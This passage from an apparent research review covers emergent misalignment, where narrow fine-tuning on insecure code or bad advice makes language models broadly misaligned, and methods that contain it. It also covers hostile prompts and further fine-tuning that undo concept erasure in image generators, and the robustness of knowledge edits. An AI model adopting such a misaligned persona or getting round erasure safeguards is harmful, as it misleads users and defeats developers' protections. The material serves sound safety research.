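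Drake and Eberstadt acknowledge that their direct measure of distance is weak. Their account correctly predicted that bad medical advice would spread under LoRA, but the main comparison covers one model family, and many supporting experiments used only one training run. They also can't explain with confidence why insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. OpenAI has not reported whether that training changed all the parameters, and insecure code may be closer to the persona in that model.

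### Attention or MLP adapters

No published study appears to have compared how widely misalignment spreads when attention-only and MLP-only adapters are trained on the same harmful examples. Most studies adapt both components, while Wang, Engels and colleagues, and Turner and colleagues, put their adapters on MLPs. MLPs are prominent in this research because of where researchers put the adapters, so their prominence isn't evidence that attention adapters would produce narrower changes.

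The structure of attention allows it to add a constant vector too. Suppose an adapter on the value matrix adds nearly the same vector *d* for every token. Attention mixes these vectors in proportions *a* that sum to one, so the mixture also changes by

$$\sum_j a_j d = d$$

This holds regardless of which tokens the layer attends to. An adapter on the output matrix can have the same effect if its response to the average input dominates. Adapters on the query and key matrices could produce a broad effect only by increasing attention to content that was already there. None of this shows how training on harmful examples would change attention.

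Haseeb and Tahir (October 2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, provide evidence that attention helps produce emergent misalignment. They studied three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, each trained on a different kind of harmful advice with adapters on attention and the MLPs. For each version, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's activations toward misalignment. Of the 368 candidate heads, three ranked in the top five for all three versions.

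They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads in each misaligned model with those from the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
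| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Restoring a few heads greatly reduced misalignment without making the answers less coherent, although the test used only nine prompts. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable across models. Copying their outputs from one misaligned model into another reproduced 59% to 119% of their original effect on which of two fixed answers the model favored.

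The harmful training may have made its most important weight changes outside these heads. An MLP adapter in an earlier layer changes the inputs to later attention heads, which can then produce different outputs even if their own weights stay the same. Haseeb and Tahir adapted attention and the MLPs together and searched only among attention heads, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the attention changes from those of the MLP changes.

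The closest comparisons between attention and MLPs are about the opposite change, making a model safer. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied either all the attention matrices or all the MLP matrices from a safety-trained model into the version without that training. The models with transplanted MLPs performed strongly, and the paper places refusal behavior mainly in the MLPs and middle layers. But the MLPs also contain most of the weights in such models. The attention and MLP weights had also been trained together, so the transplants don't show what would happen if training changed only one set.

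*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared adapter placements during safety training. Adapting only the MLP layers gave about the same balance between safety and reasoning ability as adapting both the attention and MLP layers. Adapting only the up-projection worked well, while adapting only the down-projection was noticeably worse. However, adapting a single down-projection can be enough to cause emergent misalignment, so the best placement for safety training may differ from the one that most easily causes misalignment.

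### Narrowing the change without moving the edit

Developers can leave adapters where they are and change what the training rewards or allows. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept-ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the model's activations throughout training. If the columns of *P* are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the method replaces each affected activation *h* with

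$$h' = h - PP^{T}h$$

The developer removes those directions only during training, so training can't use them to reduce the error and the model has to learn the task another way. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B.

Drake and Eberstadt removed their single persona direction in the same way while training rank-32 adapters on insecure code. Among coherent answers in ordinary prose, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. Both models wrote insecure code about 8% to 10% of the time. The adapters had the same rank and covered the same matrices, so the difference in misalignment came from which direction they removed.

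Removing too much can prevent the model from learning the narrow task. When Nadaf removed the persona directions while training on harmful advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing random directions left them at 27.5%. But the model's score for learning the intended bad advice also fell, from 0.902 to zero. The result shows that these directions matter for the training, but not that they can separate broad misalignment from the narrow behavior.

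Nadaf also tried removing the directions from the weight updates instead of the activations. This had no effect, with misalignment at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Preventing a matrix from writing along a direction doesn't stop other parts of the model from producing activations along it. Nadaf trained fewer kinds of matrix in this experiment than in the activation experiment, so the two results aren't a direct comparison of weights and activations.

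Pushing activations away from the persona is riskier than removing the persona from them. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed activations away from it during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter one. Pushing in random directions did not increase misalignment. They suggest that training compensated for the push by moving the model further toward the persona.

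Changing how the training examples are presented can also narrow the effect. Tan and colleagues (2025) developed inoculation prompting, which adds text to the training prompts that explicitly asks for the unwanted behavior or makes it legitimate. When Drake and Eberstadt described the insecure code as a requested security exercise, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero with the same adapters. The share of the model's coherent code that was insecure also fell, from 27.8% to 9.7%, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning the task less well.

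An adapter's form can matter as well as its location. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* tried to collect unwanted behavior in one adapter that developers could later remove, and found that LoRA separated the behavior less well than small additional MLPs running alongside the model's own. When two additions to the same weight matrix have no rank restriction, any example allowed to update both gives them identical gradients, so they tend to learn the same things. Low-rank adapters may have a weaker version of this problem. Each separate MLP computes its own hidden activations, so two of them can learn different things from the same example.

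Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalized specific internal features instead of removing directions completely. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after training on bad financial advice and found 20 features in layer 20 that could both cause and reduce misalignment. They then trained the original model again with a penalty whenever one of these features moved further toward misalignment than in the original model. For features that become more active with misalignment, the training objective was

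$$L_{task} + \lambda \sum_k \max\!\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{original}\big)^2$$

where *z*ₖ is the activity of feature *k* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar term penalized decreases in features that become less active with misalignment.

Penalizing the same features worked for six kinds of harmful training data. On average, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by 93% and reduced how often the model gave the intended bad advice by only about 4%. Penalizing random features did not have the same effect. The method also gave a better balance between narrowing the change and learning the task than inoculation prompting or a general penalty for departing from the original model.

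Training only the layers up to the penalized one improved the results further. It reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% while keeping incoherence near its original level. With adapters in all layers, the strongest penalty reduced misalignment to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Layers after the penalized one receive no training signal from the penalty, so if they are trained too, they can learn to work around it.

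When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties and even with the later layers frozen. Replacing the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model eliminated the misalignment, so the signal had already formed by that layer. Training had apparently led the earlier layers to use other features that produced the same behavior. Penalizing these features as well kept misalignment lower.

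## Tests with unusual prompts and further training

How broad an edit appears to be can depend on which prompts the testers choose and on what happens to the model afterwards, as when the misalignment returned with longer training.

An edit can look broader than it is when the test prompts are too ordinary. Lee, Kim and Hwang measured how often Stable Diffusion produced nudity after different erasures. ESD lowered the rate from 17.80% to 3.78% on the I2P prompts, but only from 95.79% to 78.95% on prompts designed to get around an erasure. The I2P result alone would suggest that ESD had removed most of the concept, but the model could still draw it.

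An edit can also look narrower than it is. A model edited to place the Louvre in Rome may still answer a question about another museum correctly, but get it wrong if the previous sentence mentions the Louvre. To check for both kinds of error, researchers stress-test the edited model by changing the wording or context of a prompt, or by training the model further on something unrelated.

### Hostile prompts and the choice of site

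Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared the text encoder with the denoising network as places to make an erasure that resists hostile prompts. Their method, AdvUnlearn, repeats two steps. It first searches for a prompt *c*\* that makes the current model produce the erased concept. It then trains the model to apply ESD's objective to that prompt, while penalizing changes to its predictions for ordinary prompts *c′*:

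$$L = L_{ESD}(c^*) + \gamma\,\lVert \epsilon(x_t, c') - \epsilon^*(x_t, c')\rVert^2$$

As before, ε is the edited model's noise prediction and ε\* is the original model's. The number γ sets the strength of the penalty, which uses 243 ordinary prompts such as "a photo of [object]".

The table shows results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID measures how much generated pictures, as a group, differ from real ones, so lower is better.

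| Method | Part trained | Hostile prompts that succeeded | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| ESD with hostile prompts, no penalty | Denoising network | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoising network | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Applying ESD to the text encoder stopped nearly all the hostile prompts but badly reduced the quality of ordinary pictures. That loss of quality may explain some of the protection, since a model that draws everything poorly will also draw nudity poorly. Adding AdvUnlearn's penalty and hostile prompts to the training restored most of the picture quality but let more hostile prompts succeed.

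The two AdvUnlearn results give the fairest comparison of the sites, because the objective was the same and the FID scores were close. Hostile prompts succeeded about a third as often when training changed the text encoder as when it changed the denoising network. This is probably because every prompt passes through the encoder, so an edit there can give many different wordings a harmless representation. An edit to the denoising network has to work with whatever vectors the original encoder produces.

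Edits with similar FID scores can still have different side effects. AdvUnlearn applied to the text encoder lowered the score for how well pictures matched ordinary prompts from 0.311 to 0.290, while ESD applied to the denoising network lowered it to 0.302. FID hardly reflected the larger drop from the encoder edit.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the encoder's layers they trained, starting from the first. For nudity, protection grew as they trained more layers, and training only the earliest ones was not enough. For objects and styles, training the first layer alone worked well. The objective also matters, since HiRM changes only the first block and still reduced the success rate of the same kind of attack on nudity from 78.17% to 22.54%.

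Resistance to one kind of hostile prompt doesn't guarantee resistance to others. After AdvUnlearn erased Van Gogh's style, 2% of the standard hostile prompts succeeded, compared with 36% after ESD. A stronger attack, not limited to ordinary written text, succeeded against AdvUnlearn 28% of the time for Van Gogh's style and 39.44% of the time for nudity.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Receler* that edits to the key and value matrices of cross-attention are especially easy to get around by rewording the prompt. A model edited to remove "car" may still draw a jeep, because the edit changes its response to particular text without teaching it that a jeep is a kind of car. Their method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network after each cross-attention layer, where the text has already influenced the picture. Together, these networks are 0.37% of the size of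 the denoising network. Training uses hostile prompts, as in AdvUnlearn, and penalizes changes to parts of the picture only weakly connected to the concept's name.

### Moving an edited text encoder to another model

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the text encoder they had edited for Stable Diffusion 1.4 works in other image generators by putting it into three of them without further training.

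| Model | Hostile prompts that succeeded, original encoder | With the edited encoder | FID, original encoder | With the edited encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 |

The edit worked best in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which closely resembles the model the edit was made for. DreamShaper and Protogen are customized image models, and their denoising networks may respond differently to the same text vectors.

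Lee, Kim and Hwang moved text encoders edited with HiRM into Flux, a model whose design differs considerably from Stable Diffusion's. On three sets of adversarial prompts, the rate of nudity fell from 87–88% to 38–44%, and images matched ordinary captions at least as well as before. With an encoder edited using Diff-QuickFix, the rate fell only to 52–64%, so editing the text encoder is not enough to ensure that a change transfers well.

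The transfer to Flux was also incomplete. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the HiRM edit reduced the rates on these prompts to between 0% and about 2%. Flux also uses a second text encoder, T5, which the edit did not change, so information about the concept may still reach the image through T5.

Combining edits at two sites gave better protection. With ESD training on Flux itself, the rates on the same three sets were 33–41%, and adding the HiRM encoder reduced them to 4–13%. The score for matching ordinary captions fell only from 0.307 to 0.306. One edit evidently stopped some prompts that got past the other.

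### Erased concepts after further training

People often train open image models further to add a subject or style of their own. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this brings erased concepts back. They trained edited models for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog, using DreamBooth, LoRA or Custom Diffusion. None of the erased concepts was related to dogs.

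The table shows how often prompts likely to produce nudity did so before and after this training. Co-Erasing uses pictures as well as text to define the concept, and ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning while it erases. SHACE is Li and colleagues' proposed method.

| Erasure method | Before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% |
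| Unified Concept Editing | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

Co-Erasing and SHACE seemed to suppress nudity equally well before DreamBooth training on dog images, but much more nudity returned with Co-Erasing afterward. The change was even larger with hostile prompts, whose success rate against Co-Erasing rose from 12% to 77%.

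Some erased concepts returned after further training, but others didn't. With Unified Concept Editing, 2% of prompts produced Van Gogh's style both before and after DreamBooth. With ESD, the share of prompts that produced guns rose from 2% to 24% after DreamBooth but only to 6% after LoRA. Testing a single concept or training method is therefore a poor way to judge how durable an erasure is.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of edit site when they varied which cross-attention heads the erasure could change. They first trained the original model on several unrelated subjects and ranked the heads by how little their outputs changed. They then erased guns while leaving 30 heads unedited, choosing those heads in a different way for each run, and trained each edited model on the dog pictures with DreamBooth. They did not compare erasures made with the same objective in different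 components, such as cross-attention and the text encoder.

| Heads left unedited | Ordinary prompts that produced guns, before | After | Hostile prompts that succeeded, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 34% | 4% | 44% |
| 30 most stable | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| 30 at random | 2% | 4% | 34% | 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% | 4% | 28% | 38% |

The researchers argue that later training tends to return the stable heads to their original behavior, which undoes any erasure stored there. As evidence, they report that these heads' outputs ended up closer to the original model's than other heads' outputs did.

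The results only partly support this explanation. On ordinary prompts, leaving out random heads or the least stable heads prevented guns from returning just as well as leaving out the most stable ones. Choosing stable heads mainly helped against hostile prompts, and most of that advantage existed before the dog training. All the rates are multiples of 2%, so each test probably used about 50 prompts, and the smallest differences may come from one or two pictures.

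Li and colleagues acknowledge that no current method of this kind, including theirs, is guaranteed to withstand training on pictures of the erased concept itself.

### An edited fact before an unrelated question

Specificity tests for language models usually use prompts about a similar subject that don't mention the edited one. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) made a harder version of CounterFact, called CounterFact+, by putting the edited fact before each prompt. For an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, one prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The model should still give "French" a higher probability than "English".

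These are the shares of cases that passed in GPT-J:

| Model | Question alone | Edited fact first |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer with a cap | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model's score also fell on the new test, probably because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. But it fell by 20 points, compared with 46 for the model edited with ROME. Mentioning the edited subject therefore caused errors that the ordinary test had missed.

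The best method also changed, from MEMIT when the question stood alone to capped fine-tuning when the edited fact came first. Capped fine-tuning is weaker on paraphrases, so it may have avoided these errors because it had less effect on the model. All three methods edit MLPs, so the type of component can't explain the difference.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also compared the models' full predictions, because an edit can make words such as "Vatican" more likely without making "Rome" the answer. Let *P*(*w*) be the original model's probability for the next token *w*, and *P*\*(*w*) the edited model's. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

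$$D_{KL}(P \,\Vert\, P^*) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities for every token. Placing the edited fact first made it about five times as large for ROME in GPT-J and more than ten times as large for MEMIT. For capped fine-tuning, it became only about 1.6 times as large.

### How unedited attention spreads an edit

*Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traced these errors to attention heads that the edit had not changed. Heads in later layers can attend too much to the subject's last token, where ROME's edit takes effect, and copy the new answer into unrelated sentences.

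To test this, they ran the edited model on prompts that began with the edited fact and copied some of its activations into the original model. Copying attention outputs from six neighboring layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 3.74 percentage points. Replacing all the activations, which is equivalent to using the edited model, lowered it by 5.26 points. Copying MLP outputs near the edit lowered it by up to 4.59 points. These effects overlap because a change in an early MLP also changes the attention outputs that follow it.

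The model was also more likely to give the edited answer in error when the most affected heads had a larger increase in attention to the edited subject, with a correlation of 0.55. To test the role of attention directly, Wang and colleagues replaced the attention proportions in ten neighboring layers of the edited model with those from the original model. This cut the probability of the edited answer by 54% in one specificity test and by 90% in another.

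They then changed the editing procedure without moving the edit. While searching for the vector that the MLP should write, they added a penalty for shifts in attention:

$$L = L_{edit} + \gamma \sum_{h} D_{KL}(A_h \,\Vert\, A_h^*)$$

Here *A*ₕ is the original set of attention proportions in head *h*, and *A*ₕ\* is the set after the edit. The sum includes only heads that give the edited subject more attention than any head in the same layer originally did.

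The next table compares ROME with and without this penalty in GPT-J. After an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, for example, a question about "other properties" would be what color the tower is.

| Model | Paraphrases | Edited fact first | Other properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.70% | 61.99% | 79.73% |
| ROME | 99.58% | 30.42% | 11.94% |
| ROME with the penalty | 96.36% | 49.35% | 27.75% |

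The penalty reversed more than half of the damage when the edited fact came first, and the edit still worked on nearly all paraphrases. The penalty helped less with other properties of the subject, probably because the edited MLP still writes the same vector whichever property the question is about.

### Whether an edit reaches the consequences of a fact

An edit to one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits test to check for such consequences. They counted only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model had output correctly before the edit.

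This table gives average accuracy in GPT-2 XL for three editing methods. The examples describe an edit that gives Prince a new sibling.

| What the question tests | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
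| Indirect references to the subject | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Facts that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The edits were therefore too narrow, because most of the consequences did not follow, and also too broad, because many facts about the subject that should have stayed the same were lost. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to Llama, the model gave the original answer in only 20.5% of cases, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%.

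Accuracy remained high, at least 86.8% in every setting, when prompts used another name for the subject. Yao and colleagues found much lower accuracy with other names, but the tests count different edits and questions, and some alternative names in RippleEdits, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", contain the original name.

Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and stated the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that". This scored an average of 29 points higher than ROME in the seven-billion-parameter Llama and more than 10 points higher in GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model. The models could therefore often infer a fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt, but not when ROME had written it into an MLP. None of these tests compared an MLP edit with an attention edit of the same fact.

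### Edited facts after further training

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, edited facts in several language models and then trained the models on 170,000 commonsense questions. This training usually weakened the edits, but by very different amounts. After 100 MEMIT edits, full fine-tuning lowered the edits' success rate from 99.1% to 98.0% in GPT-J, but from 86.0% to 22.7% in Llama 2 7B. LoRA training lowered the success rate to 88.8% in GPT-J and 76.3% in Llama 2. Both models also learned the new questions much less well with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, so the settings used for full fine-tuning may have been unsuitable.

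Edits to the same kind of parameter can differ in how well they survive further training. After LoRA training of Llama 2, the success rate of 100 AlphaEdit edits fell from 93.3% to 58.0%. This drop was much larger than with MEMIT, although both methods change MLPs. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that matter little to the model's existing knowledge, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training does little to preserve changes in those directions.

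They then trained only the layers that AlphaEdit had changed, or only the other layers. The table shows the share of CounterFact edits in Llama 2 that still passed, meaning that the new answer was more probable than the old one. About 20% would pass without any edit, and 96% to 100% passed before this training.

| Further training | After 100 edits | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Every parameter | 48.0% | 48.6% |
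| Adapters in all layers | 61–66% | 52–57% |
| Adapters in the edited layers only | 66.0% | 57.8% |
| Adapters in the other layers only | 72.0% | 60.3% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that training the unedited layers impairs more edits than full fine-tuning does, but the figures in the table contradict this. Their comparison used adapters in all layers, not full fine-tuning, and they reported that 98.00% and 90.55% of edits survived. Both percentages match the paper's results for GPT-2 XL, whereas the table shows its main results for Llama 2, so a copying error seems likely. In the Llama 2 results, all three adapter placements removed similar numbers of edits, and full fine-tuning removed the most.

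The evidence is stronger that many edits stopped working even though the edited weights had not changed. Training only the other layers reduced success on the original prompts from 96% to 72%, and on paraphrases from 87.5% to 64%. An edit therefore depends on the unedited weights to trigger it and to turn its output into an answer.

The same algebra that predicts which inputs an edit affects shows how this can happen. A rank-one edit adds *u*(*v*ᵀ*x*) to a layer's output. If training changes the earlier layers, the edited layer receives *x* + *e* instead of *x*, and the addition becomes

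$$u\,(v^{T}x + v^{T}e)$$

Suppose *v*ᵀ*x* was 1 and *v*ᵀ*e* is −0.4. The edit then has 60% of its original effect, although neither *u* nor *v* has changed. Training the later layers can also weaken an edit by changing how they respond to *u* or by adding something that outweighs it.

Further training changed the models' activations much more than the edits had, and in directions nearly perpendicular to the edits' changes. This fits the idea that later training outweighs edits more than it reverses them. Cheng and colleagues did not separately train the layers before and after the edit, so it is unclear whether the edits failed mainly because their inputs changed or because later layers used their outputs differently.

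Training only the edited layers also taught the model less. After 100 edits, it answered 65.4% of the new questions correctly, compared with 80.6% when training covered only the other layers. A developer who retrained only the edited layers to remove unwanted edits would therefore lose much of the benefit of the new training, and about two-thirds of the edits would still pass testing. The best site to edit may also depend on how well edits survive further training. Yang and colleagues tested their 160 edited versions of Llama 3 without further training, so their ranking of sites may not hold for models that developers later fine-tune.
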